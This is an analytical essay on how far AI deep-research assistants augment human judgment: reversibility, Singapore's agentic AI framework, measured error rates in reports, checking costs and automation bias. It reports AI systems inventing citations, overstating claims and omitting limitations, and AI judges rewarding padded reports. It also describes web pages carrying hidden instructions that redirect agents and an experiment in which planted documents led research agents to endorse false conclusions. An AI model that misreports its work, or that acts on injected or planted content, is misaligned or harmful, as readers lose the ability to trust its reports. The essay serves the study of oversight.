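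Web requests can also carry private data out of an organisation. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents can leak data to the outside services they use. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so an assistant connected to a company's files could cause permanent harm even if it cannot alter them. In Google's developer version, developers can partly address this risk by switching off the web and restricting the agent to their own data, but the report then lacks information from the web.

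"Read-only" can mean that someone told the model only to read, or that the software prevents it from doing anything else. The second is much safer. In Philadelphia, the instructions would have had to anticipate every harmful use of a form, whereas software that blocked form submissions would have stopped the false tip even if nobody had foreseen it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations to block an agent from calling a tool instead of relying on a prompt that tells it not to.

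### The reader's signature

An assistant that changes nothing itself can still cause lasting harm if people act on its report. Suppose a report on AI chips overstates how much memory one chip has, and the managers who asked for it sign an order they can't cancel. They will have to pay for the chips even if they delete the report.

Defenders of the read-only argument can reply that a consultant's memo or a textbook could cause the same mistake. The managers also had a chance to catch the error before they signed, which they would have lost if an agent had placed the order itself.

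The value of that chance depends on how well the managers check. Let e be the share of reports with an error serious enough to cause a wrong order, and c the share of those errors that the managers catch. An agent that places orders from its own research will get a share e of them wrong. If the managers place the orders, the share is e(1 − c). For example, if one report in 20 has such an error and the managers catch four in five, one report in 100 leads to a wrong order, a fifth of the agent's rate. If the managers catch none, the rates are the same, and the read-only assistant does as much damage as the agent.

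Whether an action can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. If the managers had 14 days to cancel the order, they could reverse an error found within that time, but not one found after 81 days, which is how long it took for the Philadelphia police to hear about the tip. Similarly, if a company keeps backups of its customer database for only a month, an agent's mistaken edits become permanent unless someone notices them within that month. A company that calls an action reversible should compare the time allowed for undoing it with the time its staff usually take to find mistakes.

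### How Singapore grades agents

Singapore's official framework for organisations deploying agents covers both write access and reversibility, and describes risk as a function of likelihood and impact. The country's digital ministry (MDDI) launched the first version on 22 January 2026, according to its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

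In its framework, IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that affect a risk's likelihood, because an agent that plans its own work is less predictable. The scope and reversibility of an agent's actions affect the risk's impact. IMDA contrasts an agent that can write to a database with one that can only read from it and so "cannot impact the database". It says organisations should also consider whether changes are "easily reversed", and warns that they may not be if they create obligations, such as a contract or a sale. An agent that schedules meetings is less risky than one that emails people outside the organisation, because it can reschedule the meetings.

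A one-shot research run therefore makes a mistake more likely, but the mistake's impact is limited if the assistant only reads. The table applies four of the factors to three systems that could produce the same report.

| Factor | Assistant that reads the public web | Assistant also connected to private files | Office agent that can send email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | Only what the request contains | Yes | Yes |
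| Access to outside systems | Yes | Yes, unless the web is off | Yes |
| Read or write | Read | Read | Write |
| Reversibility | Little to reverse | Files stay intact, but a leak is permanent | Can move a meeting but can't unsend an email |

In the framework, access to outside systems raises both impact, because an agent can leak data to those systems or overload them with requests, and likelihood, because web pages can contain hidden instructions that redirect the agent. An assistant that only reads the web therefore has some risk on IMDA's list even without access to private files. The list doesn't weight its factors, so two ministries could disagree about whether the same assistant's lack of write access outweighs its exposure to the web.

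In its framework, IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. A company considering Gemini agent or ChatGPT's agent mode could compare the product's settings with that list. IMDA also recommends that approval requests be short and clear about the risk, because a person can't do much with a long log of raw data.

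In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, a company that sells AI for office automation, scored every type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos put about 60 per cent of the requests, including password resets and access requests, in a tier it calls fully reversible. For these, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who made the request confirms it, without an engineer. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, such as security changes.

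The top tier is less reversible than Dayos suggests. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but the employee will still know what they read in the meantime. The employee who wanted access also isn't an independent check on whether to grant it. A reviewer audits a sample of these actions biweekly, so a mistake outside the sample could go unnoticed.

IMDA's reversibility factor covers changes made by an agent, so it doesn't cover a bad decision by someone who trusted a report. The framework deals with those decisions through human review. In another case study, Bank of Singapore uses agents to read customers' tax filings, property records and dividend statements and draft a memo on the source of their wealth. The system can't decide whether to accept a customer or grant credit. Staff check the figures after the agents assess the documents, and a designated reviewer must approve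 the final memo.

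## How often the reports are wrong and what checking costs

Human review, such as Bank of Singapore's approval of each memo, keeps a person in charge only if the reviewer can find the mistakes with reasonable effort. If checking a report takes as long as writing one, people have a strong reason to skip the check, and when they do, the evaluation is left to the machine along with the research. Whether a set-up counts as an augmentation tool or an autonomous agent therefore depends partly on how many errors its reports contain and how long a person needs to find them.

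### Kinds of error

A report comparing TPUs with a rival's chips could go wrong in several ways. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Error | Example | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A memory figure that appears in no source | Look for the figure on the cited page |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The cited page is about an older chip | Read the passage and compare |
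| Omitted evidence | No mention of a test in which the rival chip was faster | Search again independently |
| Weak source treated as strong | A price that rests on one anonymous forum post | Find out who wrote the source |
| Misplaced confidence | "Will be cheaper", where the source has "may be cheaper for some tasks" | Compare the wording with the evidence |

Opening the citation exposes an invented fact or a mismatched source. Omitted evidence is harder to detect because it leaves no citation to open.

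KPMG, a large consultancy, published a report on AI that contained many fabrications, according to Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI* (2026). A subtler error is to misdescribe a real source. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems a set of papers for each of several research questions. The systems claimed 38 times that a paper came close to answering the question, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. In a related part of the test, most of the wrong descriptions were in answers that still acknowledged the question was open, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would have missed them.

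*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (Azime, Belay and Tonja, 2025) documents omissions and weak sourcing in reports from OpenAI's and Google's deep-research assistants. The researchers asked both assistants to survey language-technology research on Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya, then compared the results with surveys published by specialists. The test was small, with one report per country from each assistant. Both assistants missed valuable work, and an ordinary Google search turned up more recent papers and had broader coverage. Both also cited Facebook and Reddit alongside academic papers. The researchers found little outright misinformation, so someone who checked only the stated facts would have overrated the reports.

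Agents that run experiments as well as read sources are often overconfident. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gave eight models 100 research tasks each and found overstated claims in 625 of the 800 runs. In 498 runs the agent left out the limitations of its work, and in 312 it invented a method or a citation.

### How many claims hold up

Published error rates differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* used an AI judge to compare each claim with each source cited for it, in 100 reports from each of four products. The source fully supported the claim in 71 per cent of these pairs for OpenAI, 69 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen, 56 per cent for Perplexity and 55 per cent for Gemini. In the remaining pairs, some sources supported part of the claim, and others may have failed to support a claim that was still true.

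*DeepResearchEval* (2026) checked whether statements were true, including those without citations. It found about 4 false statements in 87 for Gemini, or nearly 5 per cent, and 9 in 61 for Perplexity, and could not determine whether many others were true. A product can therefore make few false statements and still cite its sources badly. When a true statement has a bad citation, the reviewer has to find other evidence for it.

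*DealsFlow* (2026) describes an AI system that assesses start-ups for investors. Two human reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found 84.2 per cent fully supported and 93.3 per cent at least partly supported. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed correction. Of the 29 corrections the reviewers made, 12 qualified overstated or partly supported claims, 8 removed or replaced unsupported ones, 6 added important issues that the reports had left out, and 3 repaired citations.

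These reports averaged only 12 cited claims each. A longer report is likely to contain an error even if the error rate is low. If each of 80 claims has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the report has a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

Shorter AI answers also contain unsupported claims. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one claim in nine lacked support. At that rate, an 80-claim report would contain about nine unsupported claims.

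### What a good grade can hide

Many developers test their assistants on DeepResearch Bench, which Du and colleagues published in 2025. It has 100 research tasks in English and Chinese, and it scores report quality and citations separately. The quality score, called RACE, compares a report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows instructions. A report as good as its reference scores 50. None of the four qualities is accuracy, so a high RACE score does not mean the facts are right.

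*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) lists RACE scores of 48.92 for Google's assistant with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46.45 for OpenAI's. *FS-Researcher* (2026) gives 50.06 for LangChain's Open Deep Research, an open-source assistant, running GPT-5. Yu and colleagues got 53.6 with the same model and what appears to be the same software. If the software is the same, the two teams' scores for one system are further apart than Google's and OpenAI's, so small differences in the rankings mean little.

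That system scored only 46.8 on FACT, the citation score. Yu and colleagues also ran Step Deep Research, which scored 48.0 on RACE and 41.4 on FACT. The two systems' quality scores are fairly close, but an AI judge that examined the full record of each run found no reasoning or research errors in 44 of the first system's 100 runs and in only 13 of the second's. The second system filled gaps in its evidence with unsupported material in 80 runs, compared with 25 for the first.

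In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) audits reports with CLAIMPROBE, which breaks each report into separate claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It counts made-up claims, claims attributed to the wrong source, faulty citations and necessary facts that the report left out. Wu found that strong research systems could omit key evidence and misattribute claims while their scores on a rubric (a list of grading criteria) stayed stable.

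*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tested whether rubrics can detect false facts. It took reports on 750 questions and made a corrupted copy of each by changing three to five facts, such as names and dates. An AI judge failed to prefer the original in 99 of the 750 pairs when its criteria were based only on the question, and in 46 when they were based on specific evidence. Rubrics can therefore detect a good deal of corruption, but this judge could compare each copy with the original, which the reader of a single report cannot do.

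*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) found that AI judges also favoured up-to-date material, specific detail and elaborate structure that the rubric did not include, and this happened with every judge it used. In *ReportLogic* (2026), wordiness influenced the judges. An assistant trained on such grades could learn to pad its reports.

### Errors in searching and errors in writing

Yu and colleagues separate mistakes in finding information from mistakes in putting it together. On one set of 100 search tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75. MiroThinker, an open model built for research, stopped too early in only one, but in 18 it overlooked evidence it had already found. GPT-5-mini answered 41 per cent of the tasks correctly, although only 19 per cent of its searches were free of such errors, so a correct answer is weak evidence of a thorough search.

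The two kinds of mistake need different checks. When a search stops too early, a reviewer can find what it missed only by searching again. A mistake in the writing often leaves a claim that doesn't match its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced such mismatches through systems where several agents pass on findings. Most of the agents made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem shifted from claims invented by the searching agents to citation errors by the lead agent, so citations still needed checking.

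A citation check can fail completely when the source itself is false. Zhu and colleagues planted documents supporting a false conclusion and counted the reports that endorsed it. No report did so without a planted document. With one planted document, an average of 54.7 per cent did, across six combinations of software and model. Adding more documents made little difference, but their appearance had a larger effect. Documents written like academic papers succeeded in 61 per cent of reports, compared with 37.5 per cent for those written like social media posts.

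Gemini Deep Research endorsed the false conclusion in 27 per cent of reports after receiving one document and 54 per cent after receiving three. Zhu and colleagues had to supply these documents as the user's own sources, which may have given them more weight than ordinary web pages. When the three documents came from institutions with little authority, the rate was only 8 per cent. Gemini therefore discounted weak sources, but it often accepted false documents that appeared to come from authoritative ones.

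Five AI models had already identified every planted document as false. Three of them also powered the research systems that endorsed the false conclusions. A model that can recognise a false document when asked may still rely on it during a long run.

Most benchmarks measure what a system produces, not whether anyone else can verify it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, call this the "verification gap". Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83 per cent released their code, but only 38 per cent released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. They treat these percentages as rough, and most of the systems in their sample carry out scientific research. Buyers of a research assistant face a similar problem if they receive a report without the history of the run, because they can't tell whether the assistant never found the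 missing evidence or found it and discarded it.

### What a check costs

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* found an average of 78 claim–source pairs per report for Gemini, 109 for OpenAI and 25 for Perplexity. If opening a citation, finding the passage and comparing it with the claim takes three minutes, checking every pair would take about four hours for an average Gemini report, five and a half hours for OpenAI and an hour and a quarter for Perplexity.

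Claims without citations add to the work of checking. *DEER* (2025) extracted 728 claims by hand from two reports, an average of 364 each. At three minutes per claim, checking one report would take about 18 hours, though some claims repeat earlier ones or need no source.

A reviewer could check a sample instead. If each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that n claims include at least one error is:

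1 − 0.95ⁿ

Checking a sample of 20 claims takes an hour, and the sample includes an error 64 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, the reviewer needs to check 59 claims, which takes almost three hours. The chances improve slightly if exactly four of the 80 claims are wrong, because each correct claim the reviewer checks leaves a higher proportion of errors among the rest. A sample of 20 then includes an error 69 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance takes 42 claims and just over two hours.

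A random sample of 20 claims catches one of the four errors on average, leaving the other three, and has only a one-in-four chance of including the claim that would lead managers to order the wrong chips. Sampling is more useful for judging whether a product is reliable than for confirming that a single report is correct. Managers about to sign an order would do better to check the ten claims their choice depends on, which takes half an hour. They have to understand the report's argument to identify those claims, and they still won't learn what the report left out.

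The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they check. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists judge claims from research reports, including some whose answers the researchers already knew. Without help, the specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of the known claims correctly. If a reviewer notices six in ten of the errors in a sample, checking 20 claims gives a 46 per cent chance of finding at least one error. A 95 per cent chance would require checking 99 claims, more than the report contains.

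Whether a four-hour check is worthwhile depends on how much time the report saved and how much harm an error would do. If the research would have taken a person eight hours, a full check uses up half the time saved. If it would have taken four, the check uses up all of it, and a person who did the research by hand would already have read the sources. Four hours may still be worthwhile before a purchase that can't be cancelled. A full check is much harder to justify for a nightly report, since checking every citation would take 1,460 hours a year, most of one person's working time.

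### Making checks cheaper

Links that lead straight to the supporting passage are the simplest aid. If they cut each check from three minutes to one, checking 80 claims takes 80 minutes. That saving is a guess, but Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that most of the effort of verification goes into this kind of tracing. A reader has to work out which passage supports which sentence, what the assistant ignored and where the sources conflict. The researchers propose measuring the effort an audit takes, how many claims have traceable sources, whether those sources support the claims, and whether the report discloses contradictions. Buyers could then compare products by how much effort their reports take to check.

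Another approach is to change how the assistant writes. Wu's CLAIMWRITER first extracts facts from the sources and assigns them to an outline based on the question. It then drafts each section from claims still linked to their sources. Wu replaced the report-writing component of three existing research systems with CLAIMWRITER and left the rest unchanged. Invented claims fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and the reports included 1.2 to 1.7 times as many of the necessary facts. Overall quality was largely preserved.

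If errors in the 80-claim report fell by the same factor, one or two would remain instead of four. But if only one claim were wrong, a reviewer would have to check 76 of the 80 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Better writing makes an unchecked report less harmful, but does little to reduce the checking needed to be sure that a report has no errors. Wu also measured accuracy against the evidence the system had retrieved, so a claim copied faithfully from a false page would count as correct.

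When a source changes, CLAIMWRITER can also revise only the affected parts of a report, so a person has less to recheck. This could be a considerable advantage, because *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found research agents unreliable at revising their reports after feedback. A reviewer who asks an ordinary assistant to correct one paragraph may need to recheck the others.

Automated checkers could save more time. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues built one that correctly judged 83.4 per cent of claims. Suppose it is equally accurate on true and false claims, and a report contains 76 true claims and 4 false ones. It would flag about 13 of the true claims and 3 of the false ones. A person could examine those 16 in 48 minutes and find most of the errors, whereas a random sample of 16 would include fewer than one on average. However, about half of such reports would still contain an error that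 the checker missed.

### Who checks the checker

An assistant can check its own work, with mixed results. When the systems in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* reviewed their 38 claims about supplied papers, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 correct ones. Of the 14 claims left, 5 were wrong. The error rate fell from 68 to 36 per cent, which is a large improvement but still far too high for someone to rely on the claims without checking them.

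A second agent can repeat the first one's mistakes if it uses the same model and sources. Zhu and colleagues had such an agent verify finished reports claim by claim. The share of reports endorsing the false conclusion fell from 60–76 per cent to 20–58 per cent, depending on the model. The checker searched the same collection of documents, including the planted ones, so it could find the false evidence again. Adding an instruction to verify evidence during the research reduced the share further for two models, but for the third, the two measures together worked slightly worse than either alone.

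Using a different model as the judge doesn't solve the problem either. *RubricAtlas* (2026) gave two AI judges the same rules for spotting flawed arguments. One judge flagged uncheckable calculations in 32.9 per cent of cases, the other in 13.0 per cent. The judges ranked the research products in a fairly similar order but agreed poorly on which individual reports were flawed, scoring at most 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such judges may help a buyer choose a product, but a reviewer can't rely on them to decide whether a particular report is sound.

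People also check better when the machine gives them something to examine. In *DeepFact*, the specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent over several rounds of auditing disputed answers and their evidence, instead of judging each claim from scratch. When a checker shows the relevant passage beside its verdict, and not just a green tick, a reviewer can overrule it quickly instead of having to take the verdict on trust.

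## Whether readers check the report and what they learn from it

A supporting passage beside a claim helps only if somebody reads it. In ordinary use, most people don't, and when they do, a citation can lead them to accept a wrong answer as easily as a right one. If readers neither check the report nor learn from it, the assistant is hardly augmenting their work, because it has done everything except formally approve the decision.

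Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is much older than chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. The reviewers, Manzey and Parasuraman (a co-creator of the four-function model), attributed the bias to how people divide their attention.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. Managers who order a chip because a report overstated its memory make an error of commission. If the report left out a test that the rival chip won, and the managers never learn of it, they make an error of omission.

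### How often readers open the sources

Surveys of trust are a poor guide to what people do; logs and tracked experiments are better evidence. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people rated how much they trusted AI summaries of research papers without additional human checking, and the average was 3.02 out of 5. The researchers warn that this doesn't show whether anyone would skip the check.

The usage logs closest to deep research come from Asta, a set of research tools made by the Allen Institute for AI. One of them takes a scientific question and returns a cited report with several sections in about two minutes. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analysed that tool's use from February to August 2025 and found that readers clicked through to a cited paper in only about one report in 20.

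That figure misses some checking, because clicking a citation in Asta first opens a card with an excerpt from the paper, and Haddad and colleagues counted those clicks separately. It also includes clicks that had nothing to do with checking. Readers opened papers more often from reports that an AI judge rated as high quality (5.5 per cent) than from low-quality ones (3.8 per cent). Readers looking for errors should have opened more sources in the worse reports, so these readers were probably following up things that interested them.

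Other studies cover shorter answers. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues used a month of browsing data from 900 US adults to see what they did after Google showed them an AI summary (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. The chatbot replied in three sentences or fewer, with zero, one or five citations (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but did not mention the references (*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 2026).

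| Study | What people read | How often they looked at a source |
|---|---|---|
| Haddad and colleagues | Scientific report in several sections | Opened a paper in 3.8% to 5.5% of reports |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Google's AI summary | Clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Answer of up to three sentences | Checked 9.8% of answers that had citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Chatbot answer | Clicked about 12% of the time with ChatGPT, less with the others |

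The students' low rate is the most surprising, since their task was to judge accuracy. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5.

Only the Asta figures come from anything like a research report. The others show how people treat citations when they have little at stake. Readers of a long report may have more reason to check because they often want it for a bigger decision. Ding and colleagues also found that people were more likely to check an answer with five citations than an answer with one. But a report with 80 citations takes far more work to check, and Asta's users, who had scientific questions, rarely opened the papers either. One of the eight frequent users of deep research whom Pan and colleagues interviewed often wanted to trace a conclusion to its evidence, but called the process "very cumbersome".

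### Some people always check and others never do

An average can hide large differences between readers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins, which is correct, or Asian elephants. Participants could click a button to search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

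Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI on every question, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more checked such sources less often, but whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on how often people checked. The chatbot's own links accounted for 1 per cent of the non-AI pages that people visited, so those who checked mostly ran their own searches.

If a firm picked a reviewer at random from this group, it would have a 32 per cent chance of getting someone who never checks. With two reviewers, the chance that neither checks falls to about 10 per cent, provided neither leaves the job to the other.

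Visiting more web pages didn't make people's answers noticeably more accurate, although consulting another AI tool did. Web pages may have helped so little because Yazan and colleagues picked questions with misleading search results, and had the chatbot give the most common wrong answer from those results. People who searched could therefore easily find pages that seemed to confirm the error.

### What happens when people look at the evidence

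Physicians in another experiment had to look at the sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer, and could then change their own. With the system's help, their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

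The citations strongly affected whether physicians changed their minds. When a physician was wrong and the system was right, the physician adopted the correct answer in 77 per cent of cases if at least one citation seemed to support it, but in only 34 per cent if none did. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases with an apparently supportive citation, and in 2 of 25 without one.

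These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already leaned towards the system's answer may have read its sources more generously. It was also reasonable for physicians to be guided by the citations, because the system was right on 93 per cent of questions when most of the physicians who rated its sources found one that supported the answer, and on 66 per cent otherwise. Relying on a good clue that is sometimes misleading is harder to correct than being too lazy to check.

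The measured rate of automation bias depends on which cases researchers include in the total. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. The physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 3 per cent of all their decisions. Both percentages are low partly because the totals include cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician followed the AI about 35 per cent of the time.

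These physicians had written down their own answers first, but someone who orders a research report often has no prior answer to defend and is therefore in a weaker position.

Of these experiments, only the *DeepFact* test by Huang and colleagues used deep-research reports. Specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden test claims correctly, even though the conditions favoured careful checking. Each specialist had published in the field, chose the reports they felt most confident about, and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Four in five of the test claims contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80 per cent.

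The overall score also limits how many of the planted errors the specialists can have caught. Let x be the share of planted errors they caught and y the share of sound claims they accepted. Then:

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.608

They caught between 51 per cent of the errors, if they accepted every sound claim (y = 1), and 76 per cent, if they accepted none (y = 0).

This weakens the argument that an assistant which only reads is safe because a person decides what to do with the report. The estimate that managers could cut wrong chip orders from 5 reports in 100 to 1 assumed that they catch four in five serious errors. If they check one claim in ten, roughly as people did with the short answers, and recognise 76 per cent of the errors they check, they catch fewer than 8 per cent. About 4.6 reports in 100 would then still lead to a wrong order. Managers about to spend a lot of money would probably check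 more than paid volunteers do, but to catch four in five errors they would have to check every claim that matters and recognise errors better than the specialists did.

### Citations, warnings and writing down an answer first

Citations give readers a way to check an answer, but they also make people trust it more. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links to an AI answer increased trust in it by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. Their participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over it, and some of the random ones must have looked obviously wrong. People who checked citations trusted the answers less.

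Sources can nevertheless improve what people do with an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that sources help because they make checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The 2025 result doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and Aral's, because Li and Aral measured how much people said they trusted an answer, not what people did with it.

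General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. This suggests that a note saying an assistant often misses recent papers would help more than OpenAI's general advice to validate key claims.

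Changing when the reader decides and making the check easier also seem to help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the machine's recommendation. The chip buyers could write down which chip they expect to choose, and why, before they open the report. In *HANSEL* (2026), people who checked a web agent's answers with interactive evidence took less time and reported less effort than people who used ordinary source links.

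Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that wrote in a warm style, with emojis. These participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often than those who used a neutral chatbot.

### When professional review failed

The experiments mostly tested individuals. Organisations add reviewers, but in two recent cases several layers of review missed an error that a simple search would have exposed. Neither organisation is known to have used a deep-research assistant.

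In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a Deloitte review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The review cost about A$440,000. Deloitte had approved the report and the department had accepted it. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a colleague in law. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

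Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it didn't publicly blame the model for the errors. The department said the recommendations still stood. Rudge had found the fake book without methodically checking citations, because he knew his colleague's field and the title sounded implausible. A reviewer without that knowledge would have had to look the book up.

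The other case began in October 2025, when a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, whose intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. When MPs questioned the force about the mistake, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from an ordinary web search.

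In January 2026, Guildford wrote to the MPs to correct this evidence. The match it cited had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days. The correction came too late to affect the decision, because the match at Aston Villa had already been played without the visiting fans.

In both cases, the people who received the report had reason to think somebody else had checked it. The department had paid a consultancy for its expertise, and the advisory group had received its intelligence from the police. The estimate of only a 10 per cent chance that neither of two reviewers checks a report is therefore too optimistic for organisations, where each reviewer can rely on the one before.

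We can't tell from these cases how often review fails, because they include only errors that somebody discovered. They also over-represent errors that are easy to disprove once somebody doubts them, such as an invented book or football match.

Courts may catch more of these errors than ministries do. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have penalised lawyers for filing documents with invented citations. In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a reason to look up every case cited against it. A ministry could create a similar incentive by asking someone who disagrees with a report's conclusion to check it.

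### What readers learn

Engelbart's definition of augmentation included understanding a problem as well as solving it. A reader might learn from a report without checking any of it, or check every citation and learn little except whether the citations are right.

The main experiments on what readers learn compare AI summaries with web search. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (2025), by Melumad and Yun, reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants learned about a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, from either an AI summary or web links, and then wrote advice for somebody else. Those who used the summary were less invested in their advice and wrote shorter, less original advice. Other people were also less likely to want to follow it.

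The difference remained when the summary and the web pages contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun attribute it to the work of finding and combining sources, which the summary does for the reader. Participants still reported shallower knowledge when the summary came with live web links. This is a problem for any product that relies on citations to keep its users informed, because a summary with links still combines the sources for them.

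A deep-research assistant takes over even more of that work, so the effect could be larger. But the experiments didn't use long reports, and a 13-page draft contains much more to learn than a short summary. The comparison also applies only to people who would otherwise have searched the web. Someone who would have done no research will probably learn something from a report, and someone with only 20 minutes may learn more from reading a report than from searching.

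Judging by the logs, people often appear to stop looking once they see an AI summary. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an AI summary, against 15 per cent without one. They ended their browsing session on 26 per cent of the pages with a summary and 16 per cent of those without. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the type of question and each person's habits. We can't tell from the logs whether people stopped because they had learned enough.

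Readers may not be able to tell how much they have learned from a report. *Trusting the Tool* describes recent research in which fluent AI help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. Blanchard and colleagues review an experiment in which people choosing a car enjoyed an AI search tool more, even when it led them to less accurate decisions. An organisation that buys a research assistant and asks staff whether it has improved their understanding may therefore get an overly favourable answer. Asking them to explain the subject a week later, without the report, would be a better test.

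Some people read reports actively. Half the users of Asta's report tool went back to earlier reports, and readers often skipped the introduction or jumped between sections. They clicked on the supporting evidence 27 per cent more often by their fourth question than on their first. People who consult a report like a reference work may learn more than people who read it once, but the logs don't measure learning.

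Time saved could also go into checking and study. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about AI in general. On average, the scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

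The scientists estimated the hours themselves, and Google sells the kind of product the survey asked about. Even if the estimate is right, seven hours is only enough to check 140 citations at three minutes each, which is fewer than two average Gemini reports contain.

### The comparison with human researchers

Defenders of the assistants can reply that people have always relied on researchers whose work they didn't recheck. A minister who sends someone to the archives for a week doesn't repeat the reading. If unchecked help from a person counts as augmentation, the same help from a machine should count too.

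The reply is right that a full recheck is an unrealistic standard, because professionals don't meet it with human work either. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed scholars, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Among the 94 authors who answered, 39 copied reference entries into their papers without checking them. A reviewer interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) had "no impression" of any specific guidelines for reviewing citations. If an assistant counts as autonomous simply because its user doesn't open every source, then many junior researchers do too.

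But a minister who trusts a researcher usually has grounds to, having seen their earlier work. The minister may know that the researcher is good at history but weak at statistics. Careless researchers also tend to leave signs, such as a muddled argument or a missing page number. An AI report can be equally polished whether its claims are sound or invented. Users can learn how reliable an assistant is by testing it on questions with known answers. But a change of model can make both the test results and their past experience out of date, so they have to repeat the tests.

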